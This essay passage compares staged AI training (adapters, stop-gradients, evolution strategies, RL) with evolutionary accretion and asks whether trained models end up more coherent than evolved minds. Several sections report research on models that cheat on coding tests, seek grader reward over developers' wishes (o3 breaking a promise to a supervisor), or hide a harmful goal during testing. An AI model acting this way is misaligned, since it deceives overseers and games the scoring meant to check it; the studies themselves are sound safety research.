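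Robot models show why it can be a mistake to protect the inherited part of a network completely. In *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), Driess, Springenberg and colleagues at the robotics company Physical Intelligence started with a model that had learned from images and text, called the backbone. They attached a smaller module with random weights to produce precise movements. When both parts are trained together in the ordinary way, corrections from the untrained module pass into the backbone and can damage it. One earlier robot, told to put a spoon in a bin, picked up a piece of trash instead.

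Freezing the backbone didn't work either. It had never learned from robot data, and the robot scored 0%. Driess and colleagues instead let the movement module read the backbone's signals but blocked its corrections from flowing back. They use a stop-gradient operator, sg, for which

$$\mathrm{sg}(x) = x, \qquad \frac{\partial\,\mathrm{sg}(x)}{\partial x} = 0.$$

The signal passes through unchanged, but training treats it as a constant. *FineART* (2026) explains that this changes which weights receive corrections, not what the model computes. The backbone learned about movement separately, by predicting simplified movements as tokens, and also continued to train on ordinary images and text.

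The resulting robots followed instructions better and learned faster. An earlier model without these measures needed 7.5 times as many training steps to reach similar performance at clearing a table. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) lists this "knowledge insulation" among the refinements that apply across several kinds of robot model. On the table task, though, a robot trained without the block also followed instructions well as long as its training included ordinary images and text.

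This regime scores lower in the table than copied blocks because the movement module starts out random and the backbone changes. But a changing backbone is more like a brain than a frozen one is, because the old part adapts to its new role while a new part grows beside it. The gradient block has no biological counterpart, since selection acts on the whole animal and can favor changes to an old part because they help a newer one.

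### Evolution strategies

Evolution strategies resemble evolution in how they search. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, used one to fine-tune every weight in language models with up to 8 billion of them. As in the sudoku experiment, each round tests N = 30 versions of the model with random noise ε added to the weights. The update is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} Z_i\,\varepsilon_i,$$

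where α sets the size of the step and Z is how far a version scored above or below the group's average, in standard deviations.

One task was to combine given numbers to reach a target, such as making 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 (one solution is 100 × (6 + 3) + 50). Evolution strategies raised a 3-billion-weight model's score from 10.0% to 60.5%, while the best reinforcement learning (RL) run reached 32.5%. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested smaller models in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* and found that RL did better in seven of eight comparisons. They suggest that differences in the RL software or its settings may explain the disagreement.

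The variation is undirected, but averaging replaces survival, so the model can improve even when every altered version is worse. Dailey and colleagues also tried something closer to selection, moving the model a small distance toward the single best version. It still learned, but less than with averaging. When they made the random changes small enough for some altered versions to beat the original, training made much less progress. So this method works best when it violates evolution's requirement that every intermediate work.

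Most of the movement is drift. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, trained a model with about 4 billion weights on four tasks in turn, for 100 rounds each. Their theory predicts that random drift alone will move a model with d weights by a distance of

$$\alpha\sqrt{\frac{dT}{N}}$$

in T rounds. With α = 0.00075 and N = 30, that comes to about 87 after the first task and 173 after the fourth. The measured distances were 87.3 and 173.0. Almost all the movement was therefore in directions that made little difference to the task, like mutations that spread by chance without affecting fitness. RL reached similar accuracy on individual tasks, and across the same four tasks it moved the model by only 1.8.

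It isn't clear how much harm the drift does. In the same experiment, the MMLU score fell from 77.5% to 73.8% with the evolution strategy and rose to 78.3% with RL. On an instruction-following test, the evolution strategy gained 2.2 points and RL lost 1.3. Abdi and colleagues found that a model's common-sense score kept declining after the model had stopped improving at the new task. Ba and colleagues attribute such results to overfitting on small training sets, and both teams that reported them used only 200 examples per task. Ba and colleagues found that, with suitable settings, other abilities largely survived and a small share of the larger weight changes accounted for the gains.

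Evolution strategies can also train a network from scratch. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) trained a small language model this way, with populations of up to 1,048,576. But the network's number of weights stays the same throughout training, whatever the population size.

### Evolving a network's ability to learn

*Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics* describes a Princeton experiment called evolutionary conditioning, which separates evolution from learning, as biology does. Every network in a population first learns a task by gradient descent, and the networks that perform best after learning are the most likely to reproduce. Each offspring inherits its parent's weights from before learning, plus random noise, so nothing learned during a lifetime passes directly to the next generation.

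One of the tasks was to match items with their attributes, such as that a canary can sing. After 4,000 generations, the networks still couldn't do this without training, but they learned it in 148 passes through the data, compared with 1,597 for networks that hadn't evolved. Evolution had apparently left them better prepared to learn.

The journal eLife published the reviewers' objections alongside the paper. One reviewer found the algorithm implausible as a model of evolution because each offspring inherits a complete set of weights. An animal's genome is a compact recipe, far too small to hold such a set, and the experiment has no equivalent. Another pointed out that earlier work had combined evolution and learning in this way, including a well-known model by Hinton and Nowlan.

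The first reviewer also asked for a comparison without selection, and the size of the noise shows why it matters. The weights started between −0.1 and 0.1, and each generation added noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. Without any selection, 4,000 generations of noise would move a typical weight by about

$$0.01 \times \sqrt{4{,}000} \approx 0.63.$$

Larger starting weights alone can make a network learn faster, so we won't know how much of the improvement came from selection until someone repeats the experiment with randomly chosen parents.

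### What developers of leading models use

The known methods for training models after pretraining are mainly supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (RL). Qiu and colleagues call RL a critical step in training many landmark models and cite work from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Abdi and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that post-training methods were "exclusively gradient-based", which would exclude evolution strategies. But they are university researchers describing published methods, and companies may use methods they don't publish.

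In the K2-Horizon pipeline, the team trained five copies of a model with reinforcement learning, which looks somewhat like duplication and divergence. But they then merged the copies into one model of the original size, whereas duplicated genes and brain nuclei remain separate.

The companies behind Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini don't publish complete training recipes, so outsiders can't tell whether any stage uses adapters or copied blocks, or whether a new model starts from an older one's weights.

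### Which criteria matter for which claim

No training regime meets all six criteria, but an argument about AI drives may need only one or two of them. The claim that old drives survive later training depends on whether the old parts of the network stay in place. SFT and RL often leave much of a network working, so the claim doesn't require adapters or network growth.

For each training stage to add a separate drive beside the old ones, the network would need new capacity, and the parallel with biology would be stronger if existing parts were copied. As far as is known, the training of leading chatbots involves little added capacity or copying, so any conflicting drives in those models would probably have to share the same weights.

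Evolution has difficulty cleaning up a messy design because variation is undirected and every intermediate form has to work. These constraints do not apply to gradient descent in the same way, so they give less reason to expect messy designs in AI.

The lack of a compact recipe has the opposite effect. Unlike in evolution, nothing filters out accidental habits between training stages, and this makes leftover tendencies more likely in a fine-tuned model.

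## Do these differences make trained AI more coherent than evolved minds?

These differences by themselves probably don't make trained AI more coherent than evolved minds. Gradient descent can resolve a conflict between an old tendency and a new one more easily than evolution can, but only if the conflict lowers the score during training. A conflict that never comes up in training can survive no matter how freely the weights can change. It is also doubtful that accretion is what makes animals incoherent. Several recent experiments address parts of the question, but none compares how coherent a system's goals are when it is trained in stages and when it is trained on everything at once.

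### Why training might produce a more coherent mind

In *Kluge* (2008), Gary Marcus blames much of the mind's clumsiness on evolution's inability to start over. He borrows an example from the neuroscientist John Allman, who described a power plant where computers controlled vacuum tubes, which in turn controlled even older pneumatic machinery. Engineers could never shut the plant down long enough to replace the whole system, and an animal can't shut down for rebuilding either. Marcus thinks evolution therefore built human deliberation on top of older, more reflexive systems, which tend to take over when people are tired or stressed.

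Developers can take a network offline and change all of it, so an old habit need not keep interfering with a new one. If a model tends to flatter users and a later stage of training rewards accurate criticism, gradient descent can weaken the flattery or confine it to small talk.

Training may also favor goals that apply in every context, because it reinforces a widely applicable way of thinking in more situations than it reinforces a narrow habit. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* discusses two kinds of AI with a single goal of this sort. One kind pursues whatever gets it rewarded or otherwise selected, and the other does so only to serve a hidden long-term goal. An AI of either kind would be more coherent than a person, and possibly more dangerous for that reason.

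### Why it might not

If the training data doesn't reveal a conflict between two of a model's tendencies, the gradient contains no information about it. Later training stages may reveal few conflicts, because supervised fine-tuning uses far less text than pretraining and developers mostly choose its examples to teach tasks, not to bring old tendencies into conflict. The number of possible conflicts also grows quickly with the number of tendencies. A model with 1,000 tendencies has 499,500 pairs that could conflict.

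Even when a conflict between two tendencies does lower the score, the easiest solution may be to keep them apart. A network that can tell coding tasks from ordinary conversation can learn to cheat on tests when coding and be honest in conversation, even if developers train it on both at once. Both tendencies then score well, and training hasn't determined what the model will do in a situation that resembles both coding and conversation.

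Reinforcement learning can also strengthen tendencies that nobody meant to reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) analyzes such changes with the Price equation, which biologists use to calculate how the average value of a trait changes from one generation to the next:

$$\Delta\bar z = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar w} + \frac{\mathbb{E}[w\,\Delta z]}{\bar w}.$$

In biology, z is an individual's trait value and w is its number of offspring. The first term is the effect of selection, which is positive if individuals with more of the trait leave more offspring. The second term measures differences between parents and their offspring. For a language model, z can be a property of an answer, and w can be the factor by which training changes that answer's probability.

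Suppose that half of a model's answers are correct. Of every 100 answers, 30 of the 50 correct ones contain an apology, and so do 10 of the 50 wrong ones. Training then makes each correct answer 1.5 times as likely and each wrong answer half as likely. The share of answers with an apology rises from 40% to

$$\frac{30 \times 1.5 + 10 \times 0.5}{100} = 50\%,$$

although the scoring never took apologies into account.

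*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* applied this to features inside a model. It measured the features at layer 12 and trained LoRA adapters only in later layers, so a given text always produced the same measurements and the equation's second term was zero. Over 20 steps of RL on grade-school math, the equation accurately accounted for changes in the features' average strength. A feature's initial correlation with the reward was associated with whether it strengthened or weakened, though the size and course of the change could differ between features. A stage of RL can therefore alter tendencies unrelated to its purpose, some of which may conflict with what the model learned before.

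### A clash that training never tests

A small example shows what full fine-tuning and an adapter can each do about a conflict. Suppose an early stage teaches a model to point out mistakes in a user's work, and a later stage teaches it not to interrupt users who are in a hurry. The training data never includes a hurried user who has made a mistake. The model decides by calculating

$$s = w_0 + w_1 \cdot \text{mistake} + w_2 \cdot \text{hurry},$$

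where "mistake" and "hurry" are 1 if present and 0 if absent. The higher the score s, the more likely the model is to speak up, with a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). The early stage aims for a score of 2 when there is a mistake, and the later one aims for −2 when the user is in a hurry.

All the weights start at zero, and gradient descent divides each correction equally among the weights in use. After the early stage, w₀ and w₁ are both 1. A hurried user now gets a score of 1, so the later stage has to lower it by 3. Full fine-tuning takes 1.5 from w₀ and 1.5 from w₂. An adapter that responds only to hurry leaves the old weights alone and supplies the whole −3 itself. The last row shows what happens if the model learns both lessons at once:

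| Training method | Score for a mistake | Score for hurry | Score for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning in stages | 0.5 | −2 | −1 |
| Adapter for the later stage | 2 | −2 | −1 |
| Both lessons at once | 2 | −2 | 0 |

Full fine-tuning weakened the old tendency, although nothing in the later stage required this, while the adapter preserved it completely. Neither method resolved the clash by design, since the scores in the last column are side effects of how each method reached its other targets. Training on both lessons at once did no better. It left the model with a 50% chance of speaking up, compared with 27% for the other two, so its behavior in the clash is the least predictable.

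Being able to change every weight matters once the training data includes the clash. Suppose the developers add examples of hurried users who have made mistakes, and want the model to speak up, with a score of 2. Full fine-tuning can reach all three targets, with w₀ = −2, w₁ = 4 and w₂ = 0. The adapter can't, because it has only one number to adjust and would have to add −3 for a hurried user without a mistake but 0 for one with a mistake. Real adapters have far more adjustable numbers, so they could usually learn an exception like this.

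### Does accretion cause incoherence?

Both sides of the argument tend to assume that a trained AI's coherence depends on whether its training resembles accretion. One side thinks the training does resemble accretion and expects the AI to be incoherent, while the other thinks it doesn't and expects the AI to be coherent.

The craving for ice cream seems to support the assumption, since the taste for sugar is much older than any knowledge of nutrition. But it also fits the example of the hurried user. Human ancestors rarely had enough sugar to harm them, so natural selection seldom acted on the conflict between wanting sugar and staying healthy. The two drives would conflict in a supermarket even if they had evolved at the same time. The lamprey's tectum is the opposite case, because approach evolved from escape and the same tissue controls which one occurs. Accretion is therefore neither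 necessary nor sufficient for conflict, though it could still make conflict more common by making repairs harder.

Marcus's split between reflexes and deliberation is also weaker evidence than it seems. Someone designing a mind from scratch might include both, because deliberation is too slow for catching a falling cup. A mind with both would sometimes act on a reflex and regret it, whichever system came first.

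*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) tested more directly whether goals learned in separate stages produce incoherent behavior. Brown and Young trained small networks to find a colored shape, such as a red cross, in a maze. Twelve agents had one stage of training, 96 went on to a second stage with a red or black goal, and others trained with irrelevant objects in the maze. The researchers then put each agent in mazes with two objects, covering all 276 pairs of 24 objects, and recorded which object it reached first.

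The first goal left a lasting mark. Agents kept valuing its color and shape after the second stage, even when the second goal had neither. If the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the value of that feature and the agent learned less about the new one. Brown and Young explain this with a simple model in which each feature has a value and an object's value is the sum of its features'. If we ignore differences in how easily the network learns each feature, a stage of training changes the values by

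$$w \leftarrow w + \frac{v^{*} - \phi\cdot w}{\phi\cdot\phi}\,\phi,$$

where w lists the values of the features, φ marks which features the goal has and v* is the value that training aims to give the goal.

Suppose v* is 2 and the first goal is a red cross. Red and cross each get a value of 1. If the second goal is a red diamond, it already has a value of 1 because it is red, so the second stage adds only 0.5 to red and 0.5 to diamond. The red diamond is now worth 1.5 + 0.5 = 2, but the red cross is worth 1.5 + 1 = 2.5. In this simplified version, the agent would still prefer its first goal to the one it trained on most recently.

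The agents were nevertheless fairly coherent. For each agent, Brown and Young scored every object using three-quarters of the pairings, then used the scores to predict the agent's choices in the rest. Excluding near-ties, the scores predicted the preferred object 89.7% of the time. Because the scores put the objects in a single order, they could not predict this well if an agent often preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. Drives from different stages can thus accumulate and still form one consistent set of preferences.

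That figure combines agents with one and two stages of training, so it doesn't show whether the second stage made them any less coherent. The agents were also tiny, with 4.8 million weights, and Brown and Young trained each pipeline only once. They compared several ways of predicting an agent's preferences from its training history. The average error was 0.151 for the full model, 0.153 for a version that left out the order of the stages and 0.204 for one that used only the last stage. So the earlier stage mattered much more than its position in the sequence. But the version without order was only a method of prediction, and Brown and Young didn't train agents on both goals at once.

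### Rewards that continue through life

Byrnes points out that brains and trained networks also differ in where their drives come from. He divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, acquires its knowledge during a person's life. The steering subsystem, which consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem, is largely innate. It monitors conditions such as hunger and pain, triggers reflexes, and sends reward signals to the learning subsystem. Byrnes bases this division on how each part gets its abilities, so it doesn't depend on MacLean's mistaken dates.

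The steering subsystem keeps sending these signals throughout a person's life. Someone who gives up sugar may gradually lose the habit of buying sweets, but sugar still tastes good, so a single lapse can start to rebuild the habit. The person's plans can therefore conflict with the brain's rewards for decades, and learning never fully resolves the conflict.

A deployed language model normally has no such source of rewards. RL scoring stops when training ends, and the weights usually stay fixed while people use the model. The model therefore doesn't relearn habits that training removed, but any conflicting tendencies that remain don't weaken either, so it can repeat the same contradictory behavior indefinitely.

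This removes one cause of lasting conflict between drives, whether or not training resembles accretion. The difference would shrink if developers kept training a model while people used it, as O'Neill and colleagues considered doing with tiny adapters. Developers also use customer feedback to train later versions, which can bring back a habit such as flattery. A model that has learned to seek reward may also keep acting as if someone were scoring it.

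### Measuring incoherence in AI errors

The best-known attempt to measure incoherence in language models is by Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*. Sohl-Dickstein was one of the researchers, and the study follows up his earlier suggestion that smarter machines would be less coherent. It asks whether a model that gives a wrong answer gives the same wrong answer each time. The researchers divide the error into two parts:

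$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}.$$

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from one another. "Error-incoherence" is variance as a share of the total error. For example, suppose three models answer a question four times each and the right answer is 10:

| Model | Answers | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
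|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12, 12, 12, 12 | 4 | 0 | 0% |
| B | 8, 12, 8, 12 | 0 | 4 | 100% |
| C | 9.9, 10.1, 9.9, 10.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 100% |

The team adapted this measure to each task. It tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models on science and general-knowledge questions, programming problems, and questions about AI safety. For most questions, it sampled at least 30 answers.

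Errors became more incoherent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions take more reasoning, so the team controlled for difficulty by comparing longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were considerably more incoherent, though both groups were about equally accurate.

The results for model size were mixed. In Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion weights, error-incoherence fell with size on easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest, where the trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger networks had lower bias and variance, but bias fell faster. They took their results as evidence for Sohl-Dickstein's view that failures of advanced AI may resemble industrial accidents.

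A LessWrong post, *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, objects that error-incoherence is not what people usually mean by incoherence. A model with almost no errors can get the worst possible score, as model C does, and a broken model that always gives the same answer gets the best. The post points out that in another model family, Gemma 3, error-incoherence fell as the models got larger on four of five groups of questions. It also argues that the small networks in the experiment with the step-by-step algorithm had a high bias because they lacked skill, not because they had a different goal. An AI that hid a harmful goal during testing would behave well on purpose, so its few remaining errors could look random.

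A member of the research team replied that the word "coherence" had caused a lot of confusion and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise. They also agreed that some of the writing had overstated what the results imply for superintelligence. The current version of the blog post by Hägele and colleagues describes the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent, but still presents the results as one piece of evidence for the industrial-accident view.

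One commenter defended the link to AI risk by arguing that a highly skilled AI with a wrong goal should fail in the same way each time, so varied failures are at least weak evidence against that danger. Another reader pointed out that acting at random is sometimes the best strategy, as in games that reward unpredictability. The first argument is reasonable for tasks with one right answer, which most of the tests used, but weaker for open-ended tasks.

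The measure is a poor test for conflicting drives. If a model's tendency to please always overrides its tendency to be honest when a user is upset, it fails the same way each time, which counts as bias even though its drives conflict. A model with a single goal and unreliable arithmetic would show high variance without any such conflict. The study also tested finished models, not the same model after each stage of training, so it can't show whether training in stages caused any of the variance.

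Other commenters on the post discuss whether the parts of a mind work together or against one another, as when someone keeps making the same resolution and then abandoning it. This is closer to the kind of incoherence that Marcus describes. One commenter adds that a very capable agent might stay incoherent because it gains more by pursuing its goals than by making them consistent. A more intelligent agent could therefore still have conflicting drives and still do harm.

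### Does reinforcement learning favor a single goal?

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Apollo Research and OpenAI, followed one tendency through a stage of training. It examined whether RL teaches a model to do what it thinks will be rewarded by its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs. This is hard to test because a model that tends to do whatever its grader rewards and one that tends to do the job properly behave the same way whenever the grader rewards good work.

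The researchers therefore changed what the model believed. They took saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from an RL run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training, and fine-tuned two copies of each version on invented documents. In one set of documents, the grader rewards finishing tasks while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other, the preferences are reversed. The models then faced a programming task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor:

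| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when documents said the grader rewards finishing | Broke it when documents said the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in RL | 40% | 24% |
| Later in RL | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. A similar trend appeared on average across 14 programming tests of harmless style choices, such as which quotation marks to use, though its strength varied by test. When the documents instead set users against developers, with no grader involved, the model's preferences changed comparatively little.

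The later version was more coherent in one respect, because a single consideration explained more of its behavior. But it was also harder to predict without knowing what it believed about the grader. Højmark and colleagues add that reward-seeking can depend on context. A model might try to satisfy graders in tasks that resemble its training and follow other habits in ordinary chat. Their results therefore don't show whether RL replaced the model's earlier tendencies or added a strong new one.

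The study does illustrate why further training may fail to remove a tendency. If a reward-seeking model correctly predicts what the grader will reward, it gets the same high score as a well-intentioned model, so gradient descent doesn't correct the tendency. The two models behave differently only in situations like the invented one, where the grader rewards something other than what the developers want.

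The finding may not apply to every model. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after RL, but did not find the effect. RL runs differ in length and variety, and either could affect the result.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for the pressures that make traits more or less common during RL. It predicts that, with the same total compute, more varied training favors strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to reach a similar hypothesis, that enough variety in training can make reward-seeking dominant even if it is very rare at first.

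Some simple arithmetic shows why. Suppose that each time training reinforces a strategy, the strategy becomes 1% more common relative to the others, and that a general strategy starts out 1,000 times rarer than a habit suited to one environment. After 1,000 rounds in a single environment, training has reinforced both equally, and the general strategy is still 1,000 times rarer. If the same 1,000 rounds cover ten environments, each narrow habit gets only 100 of them, while the general strategy benefits from all 1,000. Its relative gain is

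$$1.01^{900} \approx 7{,}700,$$

so it ends up nearly eight times as common as any one of the narrow habits.

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* treats an AI's final motivations as depending on both which patterns of thought lead to behavior that training selects and how likely each pattern was beforehand. Earlier training stages help set those starting odds, so a later stage that favors general strategies could still be selecting from whatever pretraining made likely.

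These theories give the best reason to expect a trained AI to be more unified than an animal. The unity would come from variety within a training stage and would have little to do with the freedom to change every weight. A varied stage could therefore unify a model that earlier stages had left with many conflicting habits. But the theories are about which traits become common during RL. They don't compare RL after pretraining with a process that trains on both objectives from the start.

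### Staged and joint training compared

*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) directly compares learning in stages with learning everything together, though it measures skills rather than goals. The researchers trained models on a trillion tokens, half of them for language and a quarter each for understanding and generating images. Some models learned the three skills one at a time, in all six possible orders, and others learned them together. On visual tasks, every staged version did worse than joint training. Setting aside 12.5% of the data to repeat earlier material helped slightly, but the staged models remained far behind. Learning in stages can therefore make a model less able, but a less able model doesn't necessarily have more conflicting goals.

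*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) tested ways to make a model's answers less sensitive to irrelevant changes in the prompt. The researchers combined the two best methods for each of three models with 4 to 8 billion weights, either one after the other or in alternating batches. Neither order was better for all three models, and alternating did no better than the stronger method alone. The researchers suspect that the two objectives interfered with each other. If so, training a network on two objectives together doesn't guarantee that it will reconcile them, even when they serve much the same purpose.

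Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, used LoRA adapters to train an 8-billion-weight Llama model on different human preferences in sequence, and tested every preference after each stage. Later training sometimes weakened an earlier preference, sometimes left it alone and sometimes strengthened it. The outcome depended on how compatible the preferences were, how strong the training signal was and which preference came first. This does not fit easily with a general rule that later stages either overwrite old tendencies or leave them in place to cause conflict.
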